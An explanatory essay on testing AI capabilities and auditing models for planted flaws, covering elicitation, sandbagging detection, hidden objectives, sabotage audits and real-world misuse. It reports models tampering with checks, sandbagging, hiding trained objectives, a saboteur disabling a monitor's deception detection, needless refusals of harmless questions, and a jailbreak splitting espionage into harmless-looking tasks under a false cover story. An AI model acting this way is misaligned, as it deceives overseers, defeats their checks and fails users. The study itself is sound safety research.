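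A system sometimes fails a task for a trivial reason. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one of the problems without web search but gave no valid answer to it with web search, because it kept hitting its output limit. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, solved 26 problems without web search and only 21 with it, mainly because a sign error early in a set of linked problems carried through to the others. These results don't show that reading the literature makes a model worse at physics, because each agent went through the problems only once under each condition and one slip could change the score by several points.

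A model may also hide an ability on purpose, and researchers study this by training models to do it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR concluded, partly from an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning, that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measurements weren't misleading.

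The same review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which can lead testers to the opposite error of crediting a model with an ability it hasn't shown. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes certain checks may tamper with the checks. A model can also score well without cheating by relying on a shortcut. A classifier that appears to recognise wolves may be recognising the snow around them, and it will score well until someone shows it a wolf on grass. Or the test answers may have leaked into the training data, so that the model only has to remember them.

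Chandra and colleagues guarded against leaks by asking physicists for problems whose answers were unpublished and hard to guess. This protection is incomplete because some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving the problems. The two best agents solved 92% of the problems even without web search, which the researchers take as a sign that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. An agent that has memorised a formula, rather than seen the answer, still has to adapt the formula and do the calculation. The score is therefore evidence of skill at extending known methods, which most of the problems were designed to test.

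A memorised answer is marked correct on the original question, but testers can expose it by changing the question so that the answer becomes wrong. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail.

### The puzzle dispute

Both errors came up in an argument about whether "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, can really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested such models on increasingly difficult versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

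The researchers compared pairs of similar models, such as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better while producing less text. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around ten disks. They concluded that reasoning models "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary ones.

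*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the tests had confused reasoning with typing. The shortest solution for n disks takes

2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves

so 10 disks take 1,023 moves, 15 take 32,767 and 20 take 1,048,575. The models had to write out every move, and they could write at most 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a move takes about ten tokens, the full solution no longer fits once there are 13 disks. A model that explained the pattern and stopped there got no credit.

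Some of the other puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the study included such cases and counted them as failures.

Including impossible puzzles in the study was clearly a mistake. The output limit is a weaker objection, because the models also failed with ten disks, where the solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models reasoned less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

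A collapse in the score doesn't need a collapse in reasoning, however. If a model gets each move right with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

q<sup>2<sup>n</sup> − 1</sup>

If a model gets each move right with probability q = 0.999, its chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake is about 77% for 8 disks, 36% for 10 and 0.03% for 13. On a graph, this would look like a sudden breakdown, even though the model is equally accurate on every move. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

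The critics also asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and the models could write one, so their failure to list the moves didn't come from ignorance of the method. Clerical slips could have caused that failure even if the models were able to reason about the puzzle. But the program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the models may have written it from memory rather than by reasoning.

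Later work separated some of these explanations. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller steps, which made output length much less of a constraint. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, but they solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They split the puzzle into single moves and had several copies of a language model vote on each one.

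The reasoning models of mid-2025 lost track at around eight to ten disks when they had to write out every Tower of Hanoi move themselves, and they reasoned less when the puzzle needed more reasoning. That finding still stands, but the claim of a fundamental limitation has not held up. Within months, a system solved the puzzle with 20 disks without needing a more intelligent model.

### Predicting failures from training

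Shojaee and colleagues made their puzzles harder to see where models would fail. Testers can sometimes work out where to look for failures from how developers train a model. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that developers first train language models to predict the next word in text, most of it from the internet. They predicted that such a model would do better when the task is common in that text and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even if neither should matter.

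Simple ciphers are a good test of this. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". The decoding rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. McCoy and colleagues also argue that the models are in one way more impressive when seen as systems trained to predict words, because it is remarkable that such systems can decode ciphers at all.

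GPT-4 is now an old model, and its 13% score is out of date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* o1 did much better in many cases, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. The size of the effect had changed a lot in a year, but o1 was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was a likely one.

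A prediction made before the test is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards, because almost any failure, once seen, can be blamed on the training data. The theory predicts which kinds of question will cause trouble, but usually not which particular question. Kelly and colleagues report that 15 of 18 models failed the same question in a group of four closely related ones about spatial reasoning. That question accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three for 11 in total. The researchers had checked all four for ambiguity and found none.

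How hard people find a task is an even worse guide to a model's limits. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found both easy. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A tester who starts with tasks people find hard will therefore tend to pick ones the model does well.

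### Ceiling and floor

A model's ceiling is what it can do at least once in several tries, and its floor is what it does every time. Most benchmarks report something close to the ceiling. Someone who wants a model to prove a theorem may care only about the ceiling, because one correct proof is enough. A company that uses a model to read invoice amounts needs a high floor.

Kelly and colleagues measured both with 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that need the same skill, such as counting different objects in different pictures. The researchers collected six answers to every question from each model and used them to estimate the chance that four answers to the same question would all be right. For example, if a model gets five of six answers right, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no wrong answer, so the chance is one in three.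 They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family to estimate the probability that the model gets all 16 answers right.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

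Astra and Opus are less than seven points apart on a single try but almost 30 points apart on getting all 16 answers right, partly because small error rates add up. If Astra's errors were spread evenly over all the questions, however, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

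Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability, since the models solve nearly every family of questions at least once. But one right answer in 16 is a very generous standard, because a model could be unable to answer three of the four questions in a family and still reach a ceiling of 100%. If a model gets a question wrong six times out of six but answers its variants correctly, it may be reasonable to say both that the model can do this kind of task and that it cannot answer that question.

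Some failures are unrelated to reasoning or sight. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, and a few of its answers ran out of space. Counting both as correct would raise its floor from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Every question is in the benchmark because at least one model had already failed it, so the figures also don't show how often models fail in everyday use. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions. On the original questions that made it into the benchmark, individual people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. Nobody was asked the same question repeatedly, so the human floor is unknown.

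### When the answer key is wrong

A test of ability also depends on the tester knowing the right answer. When Chandra and colleagues first marked the physics problems, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several wrong. They went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra had solved 49 of the 50 problems.

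As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes will turn out to be errors in the answer key. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets 40% of the problems wrong, it is right in only about 7% of the cases where it disagrees with the key. If it gets 2% wrong, the figure is about 71%. Testers therefore need to recheck the key when marking a strong model, even if it was accurate enough for marking a weak one.

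Rechecking only the answers that disagree with the key can inflate a score, because nobody rechecks a wrong answer that matches a faulty key. This is unlikely to have affected the physics scores much, since the answers were numbers that are hard to match by chance, but a model and an expert can make the same mistake.

Even the problem that Astra failed is poor evidence of a limit. It asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and no agent solved it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution involves some play on the terms in the question. Writing easy questions with reliable answers is also difficult. Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy enough, after an audit revealed faults such as ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

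### Abilities that outgrow the tests

METR expresses ability as a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes as how long humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves half the time. A model with a time horizon of five hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, so it can fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones.

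Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, is now up to 27 hours for public models and doubles about every 3.6 months. They also report that abilities are getting harder to measure. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running short of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The model's estimated time horizon early in 2026 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because it had solved nearly everything in the test. There was therefore very little evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do a week's work.

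Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because it means paying skilled people to spend days on them. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Evidence about how fast models improve can therefore be much firmer than evidence about what they can do today.

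The choice of statistical method has begun to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less. Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller achievement than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

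Tasks that a program can't score are even harder to test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest a real weakness in judgement, but as with any failure, the models might have done better with better elicitation, and the results also depend on the opinions of the people judging them.

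*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons from benchmarks are far too long for real work. At an 80% success rate, extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's internal use of AI and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable because the comparison depends on estimates that convert one benchmark's scores into another's. But it makes sense that they are large, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, and much of the work in a company has neither.

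### Models that suspect a test

Using tests to predict how a model will behave in use assumes that it behaves the same way in both. A driver keeps to the speed limit with an examiner in the passenger seat, which shows that they can drive safely but not whether they will when unobserved. Similarly, a language model may be able to tell that it is being tested, because test scenarios often contain clues, such as a company with no history or an overly convenient temptation.

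AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on that suspicion. To check, testers can compare the runs in which it mentions a test with the runs in which it doesn't. If it mentions a test in 96% of runs, though, only about 40 of 1,000 runs fall in the second group. If all 40 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 7.5% on the rate of misbehaviour, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs. The 40 also aren't a random sample of real use, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without mentioning it.

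Suspicion can also distort tests of ability. A model may do worse on purpose if it expects a high score to have unwanted consequences, such as further restrictions. That possibility makes a failed test weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. METR's check on GPT-5 relied on reading the model's written reasoning. AISI now reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, so the same check may be less reliable on later models.

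More realistic tests, such as those built from real conversations, help keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested. Testers can also look for cases where this suspicion couldn't plausibly change the result. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph probably isn't doing so to influence its developers, but one that fails to explain how to make a weapon might be.

### Stating a limit

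A claim that a system can't do something is useful only if readers can tell when it stops applying, so it should name the exact model and the date of the test. The evidence for "AI can't decode ciphers," for example, was about GPT-4 in 2023, not AI in general. Even the exact model name may not be enough. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure with minimal reasoning effort and 44.7% with high effort.

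A claim about what a system can or cannot do should also state the tools and budget it had. A model that loses track of the disks when it writes out every move may solve the puzzle at once if it can run a program. The budget includes the number of tries, the length of the answer, the time allowed and the computation spent on reasoning. Chandra and colleagues gave agents eight hours for most problems and put no cap on cost, so a failure in their tests is stronger evidence of inability than a failure under a tight limit.

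Testers leave out elicitation effort more often than any other condition. They should report which prompts they tried, how long they worked on them, whether they trained the model further and how they checked for deliberate underperformance. If testers fail after an afternoon with one prompt, they can conclude only that they didn't get the system to do the task. Months of failed attempts by skilled people with a reason to succeed can come much closer to showing that the system is incapable of it.

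Under these rules, *The Illusion of Thinking* would have reported a narrower headline result, which would have drawn far less attention but would still be true. It would have said roughly that, in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 failed to write out the full solution to the Tower of Hanoi with about ten disks when given the prompts that the researchers tried, no tools and at most 64,000 tokens.

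## Checking the testers with planted flaws

When skilled people search a model for months and find nothing, that is reassuring only if such people usually find the flaws that are there. Nobody can check this with an ordinary model, because nobody knows what the searchers missed. An airport can check its baggage screeners by sending through bags with fake weapons and counting how many the screeners stop. AI researchers do something similar by deliberately building flaws into models.

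One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, such as a habit of inventing citations, and confirms that the model has it. A second team searches the model without being told what the flaw is. The share of flaws found across many such models estimates the search method's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds a flaw of that kind when one exists. A good experiment also includes models with no planted flaw, to measure how often the searchers raise a false alarm. Researchers call the models with planted flaws "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

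### Abilities locked behind a password

An early version of this experiment tested how well elicitation works. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers could use the password to measure a model's full ability, then see how much of it a tester without the password would recover.

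The main method was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer carries little information. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

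Fine-tuning worked less well without good examples. When the researchers used solutions from a weaker model, many of them wrong, performance often stayed far below the locked model's real ability, however many solutions they added. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples and rewards correct answers. It recovered most of the coding ability but did badly on maths, because the locked model gave almost no correct maths answers to reward. Testers would also lack good examples for an ability that exceeds that of human experts, since nobody could write them.

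### A hidden objective and four teams

Greenblatt and colleagues' testers knew which ability they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams the harder task of working out what was wrong with a model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how Marks and colleagues planted the flaw. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues had their chatbot read invented documents describing some 50 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend a film or urge the user to vote. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and to hide this. The replica chatbot also exploited five errors that it had read about but never been trained to exploit,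 which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of odd habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the objective. With so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for that 75% success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of flaw. The teams knew there was something to find, so the game couldn't measure false alarms.

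### Auditors that can start again

A team that knows what the planted flaw is can't repeat the same audit, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how to avoid both problems by using AI agents as the auditors. Researchers can start any number of agents from the same point and compare their results with and without a particular tool.

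Anthropic's first agent solved Marks and colleagues' game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early theory. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The most useful tools were for searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity, and an outside customer would normally have neither. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

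A second agent had an easier job because researchers told it which behaviour to test for. In 88% of runs, the test it wrote correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. Knowing what to look for can greatly improve detection. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a set of standard prompting techniques never detected a planted loyalty until the auditors were told whom it favoured.

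*AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

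The agent didn't always use its tools well. When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave it the same text-continuation method without the helper model, in two thirds of runs the agent never tried the method.

### False alarms

The *AuditBench* agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Every model had a planted flaw, so the test did not penalize an agent for always suspecting one. In a real audit, naming ten possible faults in every model would be much less useful.

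*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could detect malicious fine-tuning, and counted its false alarms. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a malicious customer can use this to remove the safeguards. The researchers prepared eight malicious models and five harmless ones. The agent audited each model 20 times, giving it a risk score from 0 to 10 each time. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the malicious cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It caught every kind of attack at least some of the time. It did worst when the training data contained only lists of numbers produced by a badly behaved model, because the numbers didn't look suspicious.

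The 1% false-alarm rate is fragile because it reflects a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the same agent caught only 6.2% of the malicious cases. A version with fewer tools caught 45.3% without any false alarms. Some of the alarms on "harmless" models were partly justified. For example, one model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text had become slightly more willing to answer harmful requests.

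*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller blind trial of Anthropic's own release checks. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide the sabotage from an audit. When asked to repair a crashed safety monitor, one of these models got it running again by switching off the monitor's detection of deception. An agent tested the three saboteurs and two benign models in about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

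The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The auditor found this evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. Random guessing would classify all five models correctly only one time in 32, so the auditor's success probably wasn't luck. But two benign models are far too few to measure false alarms. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, getting both right is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

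*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical check for sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test. The check looks for patterns of answers unlike those of 171 ordinary models. It works well when a model underperforms on selected questions or in response to a trigger, but poorly when the model underperforms evenly across questions, probably because its answers then resemble those of an ordinary weaker model.

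| Planted flaw | Searcher | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious fine-tuning | Agent with all tools | 56.2% of audits | 1% |
| Open sabotage | Agent and human | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Sandbagging on a trigger | Statistical check | 10 of 10 runs | 10% |
| Sandbagging on selected questions | Statistical check | 10 of 11 runs | 10% |
| Even sandbagging | Statistical check | 2 of 11 runs | 10% |

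The sandbagging rows come from runs with plainly worded instructions. When the instructions offered an incentive instead, the check caught 7 of 10 cases of even sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which a team of searchers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

### What a clean search is worth

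Testers can use a search's sensitivity to estimate how likely a model is to have a flaw when the search finds none. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a certain kind of flaw before the search, and the search finds 75% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the flaw, and the search finds it in 15 of them. The other 85 models get a clean result, but 5 of them have the flaw, so the chance that a model with a clean result has the flaw is 5/85, or about 6%.

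If the search finds only 30% of such flaws, it catches 6 of the 20 flawed models. The other 14 are among the 94 models with a clean result, so a model with a clean result still has about a 15% chance of being flawed. A search this weak hardly lowers the original 20%, however many hours it took.

Both answers come from Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the chance of a flaw before the search, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean search is

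p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The starting figure of 20% is a judgement, and people will disagree about it. Whatever starting figure they choose, they can agree on how much the search changes the odds. If a search with 75% sensitivity and no false alarms finds nothing, the odds of a flaw fall to a quarter of their starting value.

If we are unsure how sensitive a search method is, we are also unsure how likely a flaw is after a clean search. If all we know is that three out of four teams succeeded with the method, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean search could be anywhere from 0.2% to 17%.

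When flaws are rare, false alarms become the bigger problem. If a company received 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 were malicious, an agent with the rates Egler and colleagues reported would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. The agent could still help the company choose which jobs a person should look at, but the company couldn't reasonably ban every customer the agent flagged.

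Repeating a search, like repeating an attack, achieves less than the average rate suggests. Using chat alone, the *AuditBench* agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If the two flaws are equally likely, one run misses about 40% of them. Two runs would miss about 27%, rather than the 16% expected if both flaws were found at the average rate, because the second run tends to miss the same flaw as the first.

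### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

All these calculations assume that a method finds natural flaws about as often as planted ones. The main objection to planted-flaw experiments is that nobody knows whether this is true. A method could find natural flaws either more or less often than planted ones.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because researchers usually add them at the end of training, and the short, narrow training they use can leave obvious traces inside the model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models on an artificial task. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

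Planted flaws may also be harder to find than accidental ones, since researchers often train the model to deny them. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are an extreme case, designed to defeat every efficient search.

The way researchers plant a flaw affects the results. In *AuditBench*, some models learned their behaviour from invented documents that described it, and others from example conversations that showed it. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar split for a method that compares a model with a reference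 model. This method did much better than earlier ones on the models trained on documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for those trained on conversations.

A technique that exposes a hidden objective in one model can fail on a replica. Asking Marks and colleagues' original model to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person revealed something about its hidden objective in 11.4% of samples, so 25 samples would give a 95% chance of at least one clue. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that the technique almost never worked on a replica with the same kind of objective but somewhat different training.

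Careless training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed a planted quirk equally often, although one repeated itself uncontrollably in ordinary conversation. The researchers retrained 80 published models by a gentler method. The models that recovered the most general ability also tended to show the most recovery in the success of a tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some tools have looked worse than they are because researchers tried them on broken models. The paper proposes checking that a model with a planted flaw is still about as capable as the original and that its reasoning and internal activity still look normal.

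The objection is much weaker when the threat is deliberate tampering. A malicious customer or employee also plants the flaw on purpose, so Egler and colleagues' eight malicious models are real examples of this threat, although a new attacker may tamper with a model in a different way.

For flaws that arise by accident, a cautious auditor can use the whole range of results instead of the best one. If the chance of a flaw was 20% before the search, a clean result lowers it to about 11% at a sensitivity of 51.3%, but only to about 16% at a sensitivity of 22.2%. These figures are optimistic because they assume no false alarms and allow the agent ten guesses. They also cover only the ways of planting flaws tried so far, and the sensitivity for accidental flaws may fall outside this range.

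The best reply to the objection is to try the same method on natural flaws, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets the training change only a small share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour hidden should need only a small change to show it openly. The method distinguished five models with planted flaws from matching models without them, after ten prompting techniques had failed to do so.

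Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with no planted flaws. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they let training change 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model learned to make false claims about running code at 64% of the level reached with unrestricted training. The figure for the other two behaviours was zero. The method also detected that Google's Gemma 3, unlike two models of similar size, tends to express distress.

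This is evidence that success on planted flaws can carry over to natural ones, but it comes from two behaviours in two models, and the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it. Other researchers had already found both behaviours by other means. This kind of comparison can't include natural flaws that every existing method misses, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

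## How attackers use weak points in practice

Unlike auditors, who try to find every flaw in a model, criminals need only something that works. In a case from 2023 or early 2024, scammers used AI to impersonate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker sent them $25 million. The scammers didn't need a clever way to defeat a safeguard, because such software is designed to imitate faces and voices.

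### Reported misuse in 2023 and early 2024

That case is one of 191 that Marchal, Xu and colleagues gathered for *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They included deliberate uses of generative AI that could cause harm and attacks on the AI systems themselves, but not accidents.

In nearly nine out of ten reported cases of misuse, people used what the AI systems could do rather than attacking the systems themselves. Most of the misuse needed very little technical skill. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. Others ran networks of fake social media accounts, fabricated evidence or made sexual images of people without their consent. About 27% of the reported misuse aimed to influence public opinion, 21% to make money from products and services, and 18% to defraud people.

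Marchal and colleagues also recorded 30 uses of tactics that attack an AI system, such as jailbreaks, prompt injections and tampering with training data. Researchers carried out 28 of them as demonstrations or tests. The other two were a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to spoil any model trained on them without permission, and a chatbot that someone had adapted to produce uncensored answers.

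The researchers acknowledge that jailbreaks may happen without publicity. Journalists may also cover a case without knowing that it involved a jailbreak. If someone gets past an image generator's safeguards to make a fake photograph of a politician, journalists see only the photograph, so the case looks like ordinary forgery. The study is therefore good evidence that much of the visible harm needed no attack on a model, but weak evidence that such attacks were rare.

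### "Real attackers guess"

Security researchers had noticed a similar gap in older kinds of AI. At a seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess", whereas academic papers usually had the attacker calculate gradients to find the most damaging change to an input. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence.

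Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident involving gradients or the doctored inputs they produce. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a program that recognises websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing samples, so human experts had to examine them. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked at a few of the others, they found decades-old tricks.

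This sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had used gradients to make a page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence, that page would not be among the 9,000.

Apruzzese and colleagues also point out that attackers face a whole system, not just a model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and a spammer must get past every layer. The result is delayed, which makes it hard to learn from repeated attempts.

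Academic papers rarely account for all the money and effort an attack takes. A review of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. Most attack papers instead counted queries, meaning the inputs an attacker sends to the target. In a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach.

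The researchers' presentation concludes "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients, which is more cautious than their paper's title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of evidence as a reason not to buy expensive protection for programs that watch networks for intruders. But an attacker doesn't need gradients to find the same weak point. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best. This may take longer, but a defence that only hides the gradient won't stop it.

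### What threat reports describe

AI companies hold records of what users asked their models, which journalists can't see. Several now publish reports on the accounts they ban.

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described government-backed hackers who used its Gemini models mainly for research, translation and help with code. A few tried jailbreaks, mostly by copying public prompts, and failed. Later that year, Google described attackers who lied about their purpose, for instance by posing as contestants in a security competition. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods to work faster.

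In a more serious case, which Anthropic described in November 2025, a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. This was an attack on a weak point of the model, because Claude couldn't check the story and didn't see the whole plan. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

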